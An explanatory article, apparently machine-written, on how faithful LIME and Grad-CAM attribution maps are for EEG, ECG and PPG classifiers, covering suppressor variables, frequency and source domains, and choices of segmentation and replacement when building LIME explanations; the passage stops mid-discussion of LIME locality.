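# How reliable LIME and Grad-CAM explanations are for EEG and other biosignal classifiers, and how to check them

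## LIME, Grad-CAM and the signals they are applied to

LIME and Grad-CAM explain individual decisions of a machine-learning classifier. Their inventors first demonstrated them on photographs and, in LIME's case, also on text. Researchers now also use them on biosignals, which are recordings of activity in the brain, heart, muscles and blood vessels. Both methods produce an attribution map, a set of scores meant to show how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for any such array that a reader can lay over the input; other papers call it a "saliency map" or "heatmap". On a heart recording, the map might colour one abnormal beat red. The classifier may not have used that beat, and this is harder to check with biosignals than with photographs.

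### The recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) is a record of voltages between electrodes on the scalp. The voltages come from large populations of neurons in the cortex acting in synchrony, and are typically 1 to 100 microvolts (Lyu, 2026, *Deep learning approaches for EEG-based healthcare applications*). Technicians place the electrodes at standard positions, so a name such as C3 refers to the same place on every head. Specialists describe the signal largely by its frequency, in cycles per second (Hz): delta (0.5 to 4 Hz), theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz), beta (13 to 30 Hz) and gamma (above 30 Hz).

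An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the electrical activity of the heart. The usual clinical ECG lasts ten seconds and has 12 leads, each showing the heart from a different angle. Clinicians record more than 300 million of these a year (Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues, 2026, *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*). An electromyogram (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscle. For a photoplethysmogram (PPG), a sensor shines light into the skin and measures how the returning light changes as each pulse of blood passes. Most smartwatches count heartbeats this way.

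An artefact is recorded activity that does not come from the organ of interest, so the same activity can be signal in one recording and artefact in another. An EMG measures muscle activity, but in an EEG muscle activity is an artefact that overlaps the brain's own frequencies. Eye blinks and the heartbeat also overlap them.

### From a recording to a decision

A night's sleep or an hour of EEG is too long to classify whole, so researchers cut it into epochs, fixed stretches that the classifier receives as single examples. *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram* (Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues, 2026) divided recordings into 30-second epochs, the standard in sleep medicine. It used one channel (the signal from one electrode, electrode pair or sensor) at 100 samples per second, so each epoch was a row of 3,000 numbers. With more channels, an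 epoch is a table with a row for each channel and a column for each time step. Human scorers label each epoch, here as one of five stages: wake, REM sleep, or the non-REM stages N1, N2 and N3. These labels are not fully reliable, as expert scorers agree with one another on only 70 to 80% of epochs, according to *An accessible and versatile deep learning-based sleep stage classifier*.

The classifier is most often a convolutional neural network (CNN). *Deep Learning in Physiological Signal Data*, a survey covering 79 EEG studies, found that CNNs were the most common choice for nearly every task. A CNN slides short filters along the signal. Each filter is a list of numbers, ten of them in the network of Sandhu and colleagues. At every position, the network multiplies these numbers by the samples underneath and adds the products, so the result is large where the signal resembles the filter's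 shape. The row of results is called a feature map. A pooling step then shortens the feature map, for instance by keeping the larger value in each neighbouring pair, and the next layer slides its own filters over the shortened maps. Later layers therefore respond to longer and more complicated patterns. In the sleep network, the last convolutional layer produces 32 feature maps with 718 positions each, and further layers turn these into a score for every sleep stage. Training sets the numbers in the filters, adjusting them until the scores match the human labels.

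Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*, built networks for multi-channel EEG. The first layer filters each electrode's signal over time, and the second combines all the electrodes with learned weights. After the second layer, the feature maps have a time dimension but no electrode dimension.

### How biosignals differ from photographs

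A person can see at a glance whether a Grad-CAM map of a dog photograph highlights the dog. Four properties of biosignals make this kind of check harder.

EEG has a low signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the power of the signal of interest relative to that of everything else in the recording. SNR is measured in decibels: at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the rest has ten times the power. Schirrmeister and colleagues note that sources irrelevant to the task often affect an EEG recording more than the relevant ones do. A classifier can therefore learn from irrelevant activity, some of which predicts the label. *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* describes a model for recognising alertness from EEG that treated high-frequency noise from tense scalp muscles as evidence that the person was alert. It was often right, because muscle activity is strong in wakeful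 people. In another example, the same model relied on noise in a single channel, probably from an electrode with loose contact. ECG classifiers are also sensitive to recording conditions. When Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues filtered the ECGs of a Canadian cohort, suppressed artefacts and rescaled the voltages, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.828 to 0.995.

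Biosignal recordings have few channels. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has about 50,000 positions in two dimensions, whereas a single-channel sleep epoch is a line of 3,000 samples, so a map of it can only highlight moments in time. Adding channels gives limited help, because the rows of the channel-by-time table don't reproduce the layout of the head. *Survey on the research direction of EEG-based signal processing* points out that an electrode has four surrounding neighbours on the scalp but only two in the table. A compact patch in the table may therefore correspond to scattered places on the head.

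Neighbouring EEG values are highly correlated in time and space. At 100 samples per second, a single 10 Hz alpha wave covers ten samples, so each sample is largely predictable from the ones beside it. The spatial correlation comes from volume conduction, in which currents spread through brain tissue, skull and scalp, so that every electrode picks up a weighted sum of many sources. *Spatial and temporal resolutions of EEG* puts the resulting spatial resolution of scalp EEG at around 5 to 9 cm. This mixing can also produce misleading connectivity estimates. In *Volume Conduction Influences Scalp-Based Connectivity Estimates*, Brunner, Billinger and colleagues (2016) simulated three active patches of cortex with only one connection among them, and used a realistic head model to calculate what three electrodes directly above would record. A standard connectivity measure then indicated connections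 between every pair of electrodes. They note that this arrangement was favourable, since most real sources are not directly under an electrode.

A high score at an electrode therefore does not mean that the decisive activity came from the brain tissue underneath it. Blanking out one channel or short stretch of time may also leave nearly the same information in adjacent channels or time points, so the blanked part looks unimportant. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), one of the few studies to test LIME directly on EEG, compared LIME's ranking of segments with the loss of confidence associated with each segment. The rank correlation was 0.80 for one EEG model and −0.30 for another. *EEG-Xplain* relates such inconsistency to the strong autocorrelation of EEG. That's a reasonable guess, but both correlations are based on five segments, and a comparison between different models can't isolate the cause.

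Finally, biosignals carry information in rhythm as well as position. A cat occupies some region of a photograph, whereas alpha rhythm can fill an entire epoch and is identified by its frequency and strength, with no moment mattering more than another. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that their networks used the power in particular frequency bands to decode movements. Yet the usual explanation methods assign scores to times and channels. *EEG-PRISM* (2026) makes this objection to explanations of EEG models in general, since clinical phenomena in EEG more often appear as patterns of frequency or of source location in the brain.

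### LIME, Grad-CAM and their relatives

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME uses only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it suits any classifier. The user divides the input into parts, such as patches of an image or stretches of a recording. LIME makes many copies with random parts blanked out, runs the classifier on each, and fits a surrogate model, a simple and usually linear one, that predicts the classifier's output from which parts were left in. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit. The surrogate's coefficients are the attribution map, which depends on how the user divides the signal and what replaces a blanked part. The paper gives the example of a classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which LIME cannot explain in terms of image patches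 because no particular patch is responsible for the sepia. A steady alpha rhythm poses much the same problem when the parts are stretches of time.

Grad-CAM, short for "gradient-weighted class activation mapping", uses values from inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. For each feature map, they compute the gradient of the class score (how much the score would change if the map's values rose slightly) and average it over all positions to get the map's weight. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and keeps only the positive values, and the user stretches the result to the size of the input. The calculation is fast, but the result is coarse. In two of the networks they used, it was a grid of 14 by 14 cells for a whole photograph. Grad-CAM also needs a suitable layer. *Beyond Accuracy*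 (2026), a study of EEG foundation models (large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks), notes that Grad-CAM works primarily on CNNs.

Six other methods appear often enough in this literature to need a sentence each.

- Plain gradients, the method of *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), score each input value by how strongly the class score would respond to a small change in it.
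- Gradient × Input multiplies that gradient by the input value itself.
- Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulates gradients along a straight path from a reference input, an "uninformative" signal that is often all zeros, to the real input.
- DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), compares the activity inside the network with its activity for a reference input and passes the differences back to the input values.
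- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, and so on down to the input, under rules that aim to keep the total constant.
- SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, gives each part its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory: the average change in output when that part joins the others, over all combinations of the others.

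Every method on this list needs access to the network's internals, except for versions of SHAP that need only inputs and outputs. Researchers have tested the gradient-type methods on biosignals far more than LIME.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model uses, and its plausibility is how closely it matches what a human expert expects. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language models, draws this distinction and calls the habit of conflating the two dangerous.

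In sleep staging, for example, stage N2 has a well-known marker, the sleep spindle, which is a short burst of waves at 12 to 15 Hz. Suppose that most N2 epochs in a training set came from a machine that added a faint electrical hum, and that the classifier learned to predict N2 whenever it detected the hum. If a map for one N2 epoch highlighted a spindle, a sleep specialist would find it convincing. But the classifier would still predict N2 with the spindle deleted, and would change its prediction with the hum deleted, so the map is plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlighted the hum would look wrong to the specialist, but it would be faithful, and more useful because it would expose the fault in the training data. The muscle-noise maps in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* look odd in the same way, and may well be accurate.

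Published work does not always use separate terms for the two. Sandhu and colleagues measure "attribution fidelity" as the rank correlation between a map and the strength of the frequency band that sleep-scoring rules associate with the stage, which is 12 to 15 Hz for N2. The misleading spindle map would score well on this measure. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean whether the highlighted zones influence the model's decision, and only this definition matches faithfulness.

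### Both methods on the same ECG models

Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues illustrate current practice well because they used LIME and Grad-CAM side by side. They trained two ECG foundation models to recognise 77 cardiac conditions, using more than a million recordings. DeepECG-SL is a CNN with 1.5 million parameters, trained on labelled ECGs. DeepECG-SSL is a transformer, a network built around self-attention, with 90 million parameters. They trained it on unlabelled ECGs before introducing diagnoses. For the CNN, they computed Grad-CAM at the final convolutional layer. The transformer's final block is not convolutional, so they rearranged its output into a time series and computed Grad-CAM there. They produced separate maps over time and leads for each condition, and did the same for two models from other groups, ECGFounder and ECG-FM.

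In the examples reviewed, Grad-CAM tended to highlight what a cardiologist would look for. It marked irregular beats in a case of atrial fibrillation and, in a case of acute heart attack, the raised ST segment, a stretch of the trace just after the heartbeat's main spike. The transformer's maps were more focused than the CNN's, and the CNN's LIME maps were especially spread out. ECGFounder and ECG-FM gave diffuse or noisy maps that were hard to connect with any clinical feature.

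These observations are all about plausibility. The two models with diffuse maps were good classifiers. On UK Biobank recordings, ECGFounder reached an AUROC of 0.98 and ECG-FM 0.969 across the 14 diagnoses that all the models shared, compared with 0.997 for the DeepECG models. The two models may use evidence that is spread over the whole trace, or the maps may fail to show what they use. Looking at the maps can't show which is true, or that the tidy maps are right.

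Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues tested their models' accuracy on 881,403 ECGs from outside their hospital, but tested the explanations on only a few selected examples. They acknowledge that these examples are insufficient to establish that the models systematically rely on clinically meaningful features. In the paper's closing paragraph, they nevertheless credit both models with "clinically aligned feature detection".

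## Decide what the explanation has to show

Suppose a classifier separates the EEGs of people with epilepsy from those of healthy people, and its attribution map gives the highest scores to the electrodes over the left temple. A reader could take this map as support for any of three claims:

- Use: the model relies on the signal at those electrodes, so its output would change if that signal changed.
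- Difference: the signal at those electrodes differs between patients and healthy people.
- Disease: the signal at those electrodes reflects epilepsy.

To test a claim about what the classifier uses, the experimenter changes the signal and checks whether the output changes, or changes the model and checks whether the explanation map changes. Such a claim can be true even if the classifier performs poorly or the feature it uses is unrelated to epilepsy. To test a claim about how two groups differ, the experimenter compares their recordings directly, without needing a model. This comparison should treat each person, rather than each epoch, as one observation, because epochs from the same person resemble each other.

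A claim about disease needs that comparison plus some way to rule out other reasons for the difference. Patients may be older, take drugs that alter the EEG, or have been recorded on a different machine. Matched groups help, as does outside evidence such as recordings from inside the skull. Further analysis of the same data may not help, because, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) point out in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, it cannot distinguish brain processes that naturally occur together from those linked by a flawed experiment. For the sleep classifier that relied on electrical hum, claims about use and difference would both be true, even though the hum has nothing to do with sleep.

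How much an explanation has to show depends on its purpose. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who must know where a brain function originates before cutting, with the builder of a brain-computer interface for paralysed patients, who mainly needs accurate decoding. Someone debugging a classifier can often stop at a claim about what the classifier uses, but researchers who announce a biomarker are making a claim about disease.

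### A channel that the model uses although it is unrelated to the label

A good model can also use signals that don't differ between the classes. Haufe and colleagues give a two-channel example. Channel 1 records s + d, where s is the signal of interest, which carries the label, and d is a distractor, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only d.

A linear classifier multiplies each channel by a weight and adds the results. The best weights here are (1, −1), because (s + d) − d = s. Channel 2 is called a suppressor variable because it predicts nothing on its own, but subtracting it removes the distractor from channel 1. A map of these weights supports a claim about use for both channels, since blanking channel 2 would leave the heartbeat in the output. A claim about difference based on the same map would be wrong for channel 2.

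To find where the signal of interest is present, Haufe and colleagues reverse the direction of the model. The classifier goes from channels to an output y, and they ask how strongly y appears in each channel. After subtracting averages, write a channel x as

x = a · y + remainder,

where the remainder has no correlation with y. Multiply both sides by y and average over the data. The remainder drops out, which leaves Cov(x, y) = a · Var(y), and therefore

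a = Cov(x, y) / Var(y).

In the example, y = s, and s and d are uncorrelated. For channel 1, a = Cov(s + d, s) / Var(s) = Var(s) / Var(s) = 1. For channel 2, a = Cov(d, s) / Var(s) = 0. The corrected pattern is (1, 0), which places the signal in channel 1 alone. With several outputs, the formula becomes A = Σx W Σy⁻¹, where W holds the weights and Σx and Σy are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs. For a single output, the weights and pattern are guaranteed to agree only if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. EEG channels don't meet this condition because volume conduction makes them correlated.

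A suppressor can get the largest weight. In a second example from the same paper, the correlation between channel 2 and the label is only 0.04, but the optimal classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Using both channels raises the correlation between the output and the label from 0.83, for channel 1 alone, to 0.92. The corrected pattern is again proportional to (1, 0). A time interval can also be a suppressor. A classifier that detects a response to a stimulus may subtract the activity just before the stimulus, and a map would then highlight an interval before the response began.

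Haufe and colleagues also simulated 64 channels in an 8 by 8 grid. The signal of interest appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained three versions of logistic regression on each of 100 datasets and correlated the resulting maps with the true layout of the signal. The correlations were 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 for the raw weights, and 0.96 to 0.99 for the corrected patterns. All three classifiers put large weights on the upper right corner, which contained no signal of interest. These misleading weights were highly stable across the datasets and would have passed a significance test, so repeating the experiment would have made them look more convincing.

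After the correction, the scores no longer show which channels the model uses. Channel 2 scores zero, even though the model would do worse without it. For ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the label, which anyone can calculate without training a model. A pattern from an inaccurate classifier is also unreliable, because leftover noise in the output gives noisy channels large scores. Haufe and colleagues suggest using decoding accuracy to judge whether a pattern is worth interpreting.

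Researchers sometimes apply the covariance to neural networks too. *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* describes it for a CNN-based model, as the covariance across participants between the prediction and each point in the brain scan. On raw EEG, the covariance would often be near zero even if alpha strength decides the class. Alpha waves are at a different point in their cycle in every epoch, so the positive and negative voltages at any given sample cancel out. Using alpha power instead of voltage avoids this problem, but power is a non-linear feature, and Haufe and colleagues warn that linear modelling of such features cannot recover the true brain sources.

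### LIME, gradients and suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyzed how popular explanation methods treat a suppressor. They used one informative input and one suppressor. The noise in the two inputs has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c. The most accurate classifier weights the inputs in the ratio 1 to −c · σ₁/σ₂. With the values from one of their illustrations (c = 0.8, σ₁² = 0.8, σ₂² = 0.5), the ratio is about 1 to −1.01, so the suppressor, which looks useless, gets slightly more weight than the informative input.

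Plain gradients return exactly these weights. LIME returns approximately the same weights up to scaling, because both its surrogate model and the classifier it approximates are linear. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations also give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise is correlated. Counterfactual explanations look for the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. The derivations do not include Grad-CAM, because it needs a convolutional layer and this two-input classifier has none. The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero, including the corrected pattern, all used the statistics of the data as well as the model. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found empirically that many popular methods perform poorly when suppressors are present.

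Whether this counts against LIME depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, because people assume such an association when they hear that a feature matters. By that standard, they also fault the usual faithfulness test, which removes an input and measures the loss of performance, because it gives the suppressor a non-zero score. But that score is correct if the claim is only that the model uses the input. The criticism applies when people read a LIME map as a claim about difference or disease, which is a natural reading in medicine.

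The ambiguity matters when a map highlights something suspicious. For example, a map for an epilepsy classifier might highlight the electrodes above the eyes. Patients in the training data may have blinked more, in which case the model has learned a shortcut. Or the model may be subtracting blinks from the other channels, which is sensible. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods unable to tell suppressors from other features cannot be used to answer questions about confounding, such as this one. A simple extra check is to test whether blink activity alone predicts the label, which it would if it were a shortcut but not if it were purely a suppressor.

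In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) propose PatternLocal, which fits a local linear surrogate using LIME, a version of SHAP or gradients, then converts the surrogate's weights into a pattern. It consistently beat other methods on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of synthetic images, and reduced the number of inputs wrongly marked as important. These results are encouraging, but synthetic images are very different from EEG, and the output is again better suited to claims about what differs between classes than to claims about what the classifier uses.

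### Choosing time, channel, frequency or source

A map also needs a domain, the kind of part that gets a score. Scores over time suit brief events such as an epileptic spike or an irregular heartbeat, and scores over channels can reveal a loose electrode. Explaining a rhythm needs scores over frequency, and a claim about a place in the brain needs scores over estimated sources.

An explanation in the wrong domain can give an unreadable map, even when the classifier is excellent. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, ran ten simulated experiments on signals made from sine waves. In four, the class depended on whether a short, distinctive shape was present. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the dominant wave. These are latent properties, meaning they belong to the whole signal rather than to any moment in it. They trained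 six classifiers and explained them with LIME, a version of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

The classifiers were 91 to 97% accurate on frequency, compared with 62 to 93% on the short shapes. Yet the maps were not interpretable when the class depended on a latent property such as frequency. The study is one of the few controlled tests of LIME on time series, although it did not use biosignals. Schröder and colleagues recommend comparing methods of different types and trying counterfactual explanations if no clear segment stands out. Another option is to calculate the suspected property first and train the model on it. If an EEG classifier takes band power as input, for example, its map can show one score per band.

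*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) shows the same difficulty with a network small enough to understand completely. The network separates waves of around 1 Hz from waves of around 4 Hz. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz, another passes those above, and the network averages the positive part of each filter's output. Integrated Gradients over time produced regularly spaced peaks. The network does respond to every cycle of the wave, so the peaks are accurate, but they give little hint that it separates waves by frequency. A version of the method over frequency produced a single peak at 1 Hz or 4 Hz.

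For a network with a single filter of this kind, they also prove that the height of the frequency peak equals the wave's amplitude times the filter's gain, divided by π. So a wave's score depends partly on its amplitude, in this domain as in others.

A neat frequency map can therefore mislead. *Explanation Space* (2024) prefers frequency explanations for one dataset because they are easier to read than the time version, with only a few dominant components. *EEG-PRISM* measured the concentration of scores in a seizure dataset as their range divided by their mean, which was 4.2 for time and channel and 215 for frequency. It treats this as a sign that predictive information is concentrated in frequency. But EEG power is concentrated at low frequencies, so scores that scale with the signal would look concentrated whatever the model had learned.

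### Moving a map with the chain rule

*EEG-PRISM* converts an existing map into frequency or source scores without retraining the model. The method starts by writing the recording as x = Wz. Here z holds the new parts, such as frequencies or brain sources, and W is a fixed table of how much each part contributes to each recorded value. If the model is G(x), then G(Wz) gives the same output as a function of the new parts. By the chain rule, the gradient for part zᵢ is

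∂G/∂zᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ · ∂G/∂xⱼ.

To get the part's Gradient × Input score, we multiply the gradient at each recorded value by the part's contribution to that value, add up the results, and multiply the sum by zᵢ.

In the suppressor example, let s = 1 and d = 5, so that the channels read 6 and 5, and let the model again be channel 1 minus channel 2. Gradient × Input over channels gives scores of 6 and −5. We can instead compute scores for the signal s and the heartbeat d. The signal contributes only to channel 1, so its gradient is 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1. The heartbeat contributes equally to both channels, so its gradient is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The scores are then 1 for the signal and 0 for the heartbeat. Both maps add up to the model's output of 1, but the second map of use no longer highlights the heartbeat, because the output doesn't depend on it. This calculation uses the true sources and the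 true mixing, which can only be estimated in real EEG.

The same step works for Integrated Gradients, and *EEG-PRISM* derives equivalent rules for LRP, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP that builds on DeepLIFT. The published formula divides each original score by the recorded value to recover the gradient. EEG crosses zero many times a second, so keeping the gradients is safer than dividing by numbers close to zero.

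For frequency, W contains the sines and cosines of the Fourier transform, which is exactly reversible. For brain sources, W comes from a physical model of how currents spread through the head. The source activity z is much harder to obtain, because many different patterns of activity across more than 5,000 sources would produce the same recording at a few dozen electrodes. *EEG-PRISM* uses a standard algorithm, sLORETA, to pick one.

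#### Results on simulated and clinical EEG

The first test used 400 simulated EEGs, each with one active source at a random place in the brain and a frequency band that determined the class. Five networks classified them almost perfectly. The frequency maps showed the right band in 94 to 100% of cases. The location maps showed the correct one of five brain regions in 59.5 to 69.2% of cases, depending on the network and the explanation method, compared with 20% by chance. The average location error was about 3 cm.

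The 69.2% is weaker evidence about the model than it looks. Location was unrelated to the class, so the networks had no need to use it. Each source's score is also multiplied by that source's estimated activity, and only one source was active, so a map could point to the right region mainly because sLORETA had found it. Scoring the sLORETA estimate alone would show how much the explanation added.

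*EEG-PRISM* next used recordings from 124 people with epilepsy. The networks classified two-second windows as seizure or non-seizure with 86 to 88% accuracy, and the delta and theta bands had the most weight in the maps. This matched the clinical notes, which mentioned theta abnormalities in 43% of patients and delta in 35%, compared with 12% for alpha and 11% for beta.

The maps matched the notes on the region where the seizure began about 50% of the time. Always guessing the right posterior region, where seizures started in 45 of the 124 patients, would be right for 36% of them, so 36% is a fairer baseline than the 20% expected if all regions were equally common. The networks also never had to learn where seizures start. A network could recognise a seizure from the places it had spread to, and a faithful map would then fail this test. The 50% figure measures agreement with clinical notes,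 which is useful for a claim about disease but is weak evidence of faithfulness.

The autism analysis in *EEG-PRISM* draws stronger conclusions than its model supports. The best network distinguished 87 autistic participants from 90 controls with 66% accuracy, yet the paper presents the maps as a route to biomarkers, linking autism to delta activity and the control group to alpha. It averaged maps only from correctly classified people and windows. By the standard Haufe and colleagues set for their own patterns, a classifier this weak is a poor basis for interpretation, even if its maps match earlier literature.

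#### Errors that carry over

*EEG-PRISM* shows mathematically that errors in the new map grow at most in proportion to errors in the estimated sources. This bound doesn't cover errors in the original scores, so the original map needs its own tests. If that map reflected amplitude or chance, the new one would show the same mistake as a frequency band or a patch of cortex, which might look more medically meaningful.

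Kechris and colleagues' open-source library for PyTorch and TensorFlow, Cross-Domain Saliency Maps, is more general. It applies Integrated Gradients in any domain to which a differentiable, reversible transformation can convert the signal. For frequency, the calculation is essentially the same as in *EEG-PRISM*.

They tried it on a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist PPG. In a recording where the estimate was off by only 0.93 beats per minute, the map highlighted the true heart rate and its second harmonic. In another, where it was off by 26.78 beats per minute, the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. Across 15 people, deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 8.5 for random frequencies. Deleting the top 3% of time points changed it by 10, barely more than the random deletion. Part of the gap between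 frequency and time would exist whatever the quality of the maps, because deleting a few frequencies can erase a whole rhythm, unlike deleting a few time points.

For EEG, Kechris and colleagues used independent component analysis, which needs no head model. It splits a recording into statistically independent components and often separates brain activity from muscle or eye artefacts. In one seizure, the map assigned most of the importance to a component with spike-and-wave activity at about 4.5 Hz and almost none to muscle artefacts. Across a set of detected seizures, deleting the component ranked most important changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.01 for a random component. The researchers caution that a badly chosen domain will still produce "clean-looking saliency maps that may be semantically misleading".

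Neither team tested LIME or Grad-CAM in this way. LIME doesn't need the chain rule, since the user can define its parts as frequency bands or independent components and blank those out instead of stretches of time. The chain rule doesn't help Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM scores positions in a late convolutional layer, and rewriting the input as a sum of frequencies doesn't change that layer. If the layer has only a time axis, a Grad-CAM map can show when the network responded, but not to which rhythm or which part of the brain.

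## Build a LIME explanation and test its stability

LIME suits claims about which parts of a signal the classifier uses, because it alters the signal and records how the classifier's output changes. The user has to choose the segments, the values that replace them, the number of altered copies, and how strongly to weight copies by their distance from the original. Each of these choices can change the map, and so can the random numbers used to generate the copies.

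### From one epoch to 30 scores

LIME searches a family of simple models for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the classifier, L measures how badly g imitates f near the chosen epoch, π defines "near", and Ω penalises complicated surrogates. For a 30-second sleep epoch with two channels, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Cut each channel into 15 two-second windows. This gives 2 × 15 = 30 segments, each of which is a feature with the value 1 (kept) or 0 (replaced).
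2. Draw a random mask, which is a row of 30 ones and zeros, and replace every segment marked 0. Do this 1,000 times.
3. Run the classifier on the 1,000 altered signals and record the probability of, say, stage N2.
4. Weight each altered signal by π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between its mask and a row of 30 ones, and σ is the kernel width. With masks of ones and zeros, D² is the number of replaced segments.
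5. Fit g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₃₀z₃₀, where zᵢ is the mask value of segment i, by choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of π · (f − g)² over all the altered signals.

The coefficients w₁ to w₃₀ are the attribution map. A coefficient of 0.2 means that keeping the segment raises the surrogate's predicted probability of N2 by 0.2. The penalty Ω usually limits how many segments can have a non-zero coefficient, and LIME commonly picks them with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. With only 30 segments, keeping all the coefficients is reasonable.

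*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the many variants of this procedure and sorts its known problems into five classes: locality (the altered copies are too unlike the original), fidelity (the surrogate imitates the classifier badly), stability, interpretability and computing time. Using more copies can make the scores more stable but increases computing time.

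### Where to cut the signal

*Interpretable Heartbeat Classification using Local Model-Agnostic Explanations on ECGs* (Neves, Folgado and colleagues, 2021) applies LIME to single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database, a standard collection of ECGs from 47 people. After initial experiments, the researchers chose nine windows per beat, of about 0.07 seconds each, and 1,000 altered copies. Shorter windows would give a finer map, but LIME would need many more copies to find combinations that change the decision. Longer windows would merge parts of the beat that a cardiologist wants to tell apart.

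Fixed windows also cut through patterns. If a one-second sleep spindle straddles a boundary, half of it remains when LIME replaces only one of the two windows. That half may be enough for the classifier to make the same prediction, so both windows would seem less important than the whole spindle is.

Schlegel, Vo and colleagues compared six ways of dividing a time series into segments in *TS-MULE* (2021). Two use preset windows, either equal or growing exponentially in length. Three use the matrix profile, which records how closely each stretch resembles its nearest match elsewhere in the series. The sixth, SAX, starts a new segment whenever the signal moves into a different amplitude range. They scored each explanation by altering the points it ranked highest and dividing the effect by that of altering random points, so a score below 1 is worse than chance. For a CNN that forecast road traffic,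 changing only the segmentation method changed the score from 3.39 with one of the matrix-profile methods to 0.55 with exponential windows.

Equal windows worked well on shorter air-quality series, and Schlegel and colleagues consider them a good starting point. Their series had only 24 or 72 time points and none were biosignals, so the ranking may not carry over to EEG. SAX looks particularly unsuitable because a 10 Hz alpha wave would cross amplitude ranges several times per cycle.

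*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) adapts LIME to time series classification and reports better results than earlier adaptations on a variety of tasks. The method searches for homogeneous segments, which a University of Würzburg lecture describes as a change-point detection problem. This seems to suit EEG better, since a rhythm may start or stop in the middle of a window. However, the segments then differ from epoch to epoch, so a user can't simply average the scores of segment 7 over a whole night.

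### What to put in the gap

Zeros are the simplest replacement, but they create abrupt edges. If the voltage is 40 microvolts where a replaced segment begins, a signal sampled 100 times per second drops from 40 to 0 within a hundredth of a second. Such a step contains energy across a wide range of frequencies, and a filter that has learned to detect sharp epileptic spikes may respond to it. The training data probably contained neither these steps nor two seconds of perfectly flat EEG, unless an electrode had come loose. If the classifier's output changes, the cause may be the missing activity, the new edges or the flat stretch, and LIME can't separate these effects.

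The alternatives have problems too. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2023) tests five replacements on aircraft-engine data: zeros, ones, the segment's own mean, and two kinds of random noise. In EEG, the mean of a two-second segment is usually close to zero, so replacing the second and third seconds of a spindle epoch with their mean would look much the same as replacing them with zeros. Noise avoids the flat stretch, but it can add high-frequency activity that looks like muscle. Neves and colleagues added noise to the window instead of replacing it, which preserves part of the original shape.

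A replacement segment from another epoch is realistic internally, but it can create a jump at each end and may introduce evidence for another class. If the donor epoch comes from wakefulness, the score only measures how N2 activity compares with wake activity, not how much the segment matters in general. Taking donors from many epochs and blending the ends over a few samples reduces both problems. *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* trains a generative model to produce replacements that resemble the training data, but the map then depends on a second model that also needs checking.

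When the parts are frequency bands, the user can remove a band with a filter without creating abrupt edges in the signal. The filtered signal may still differ from the classifier's training data, since real EEG rarely lacks all activity between 8 and 13 Hz.

### How far the copies are from the original

A LIME explanation is supposed to be local, describing the classifier's behaviour on signals close to the chosen epoch. If the features are two whole channels, there are only four possible masks, and even the nearest altered copy is missing half the recording, which is a large change whatever the kernel width.

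Dividing the channels into 30 segments has limited benefit. If LIME keeps or replaces each segment with equal probability, it replaces 15 on average, so the surrogate learns mostly from signals with about half their segments replaced. The chance of replacing five or fewer is about 1 in 6,000, so a set of 1,000 copies will usually contain no such copy.

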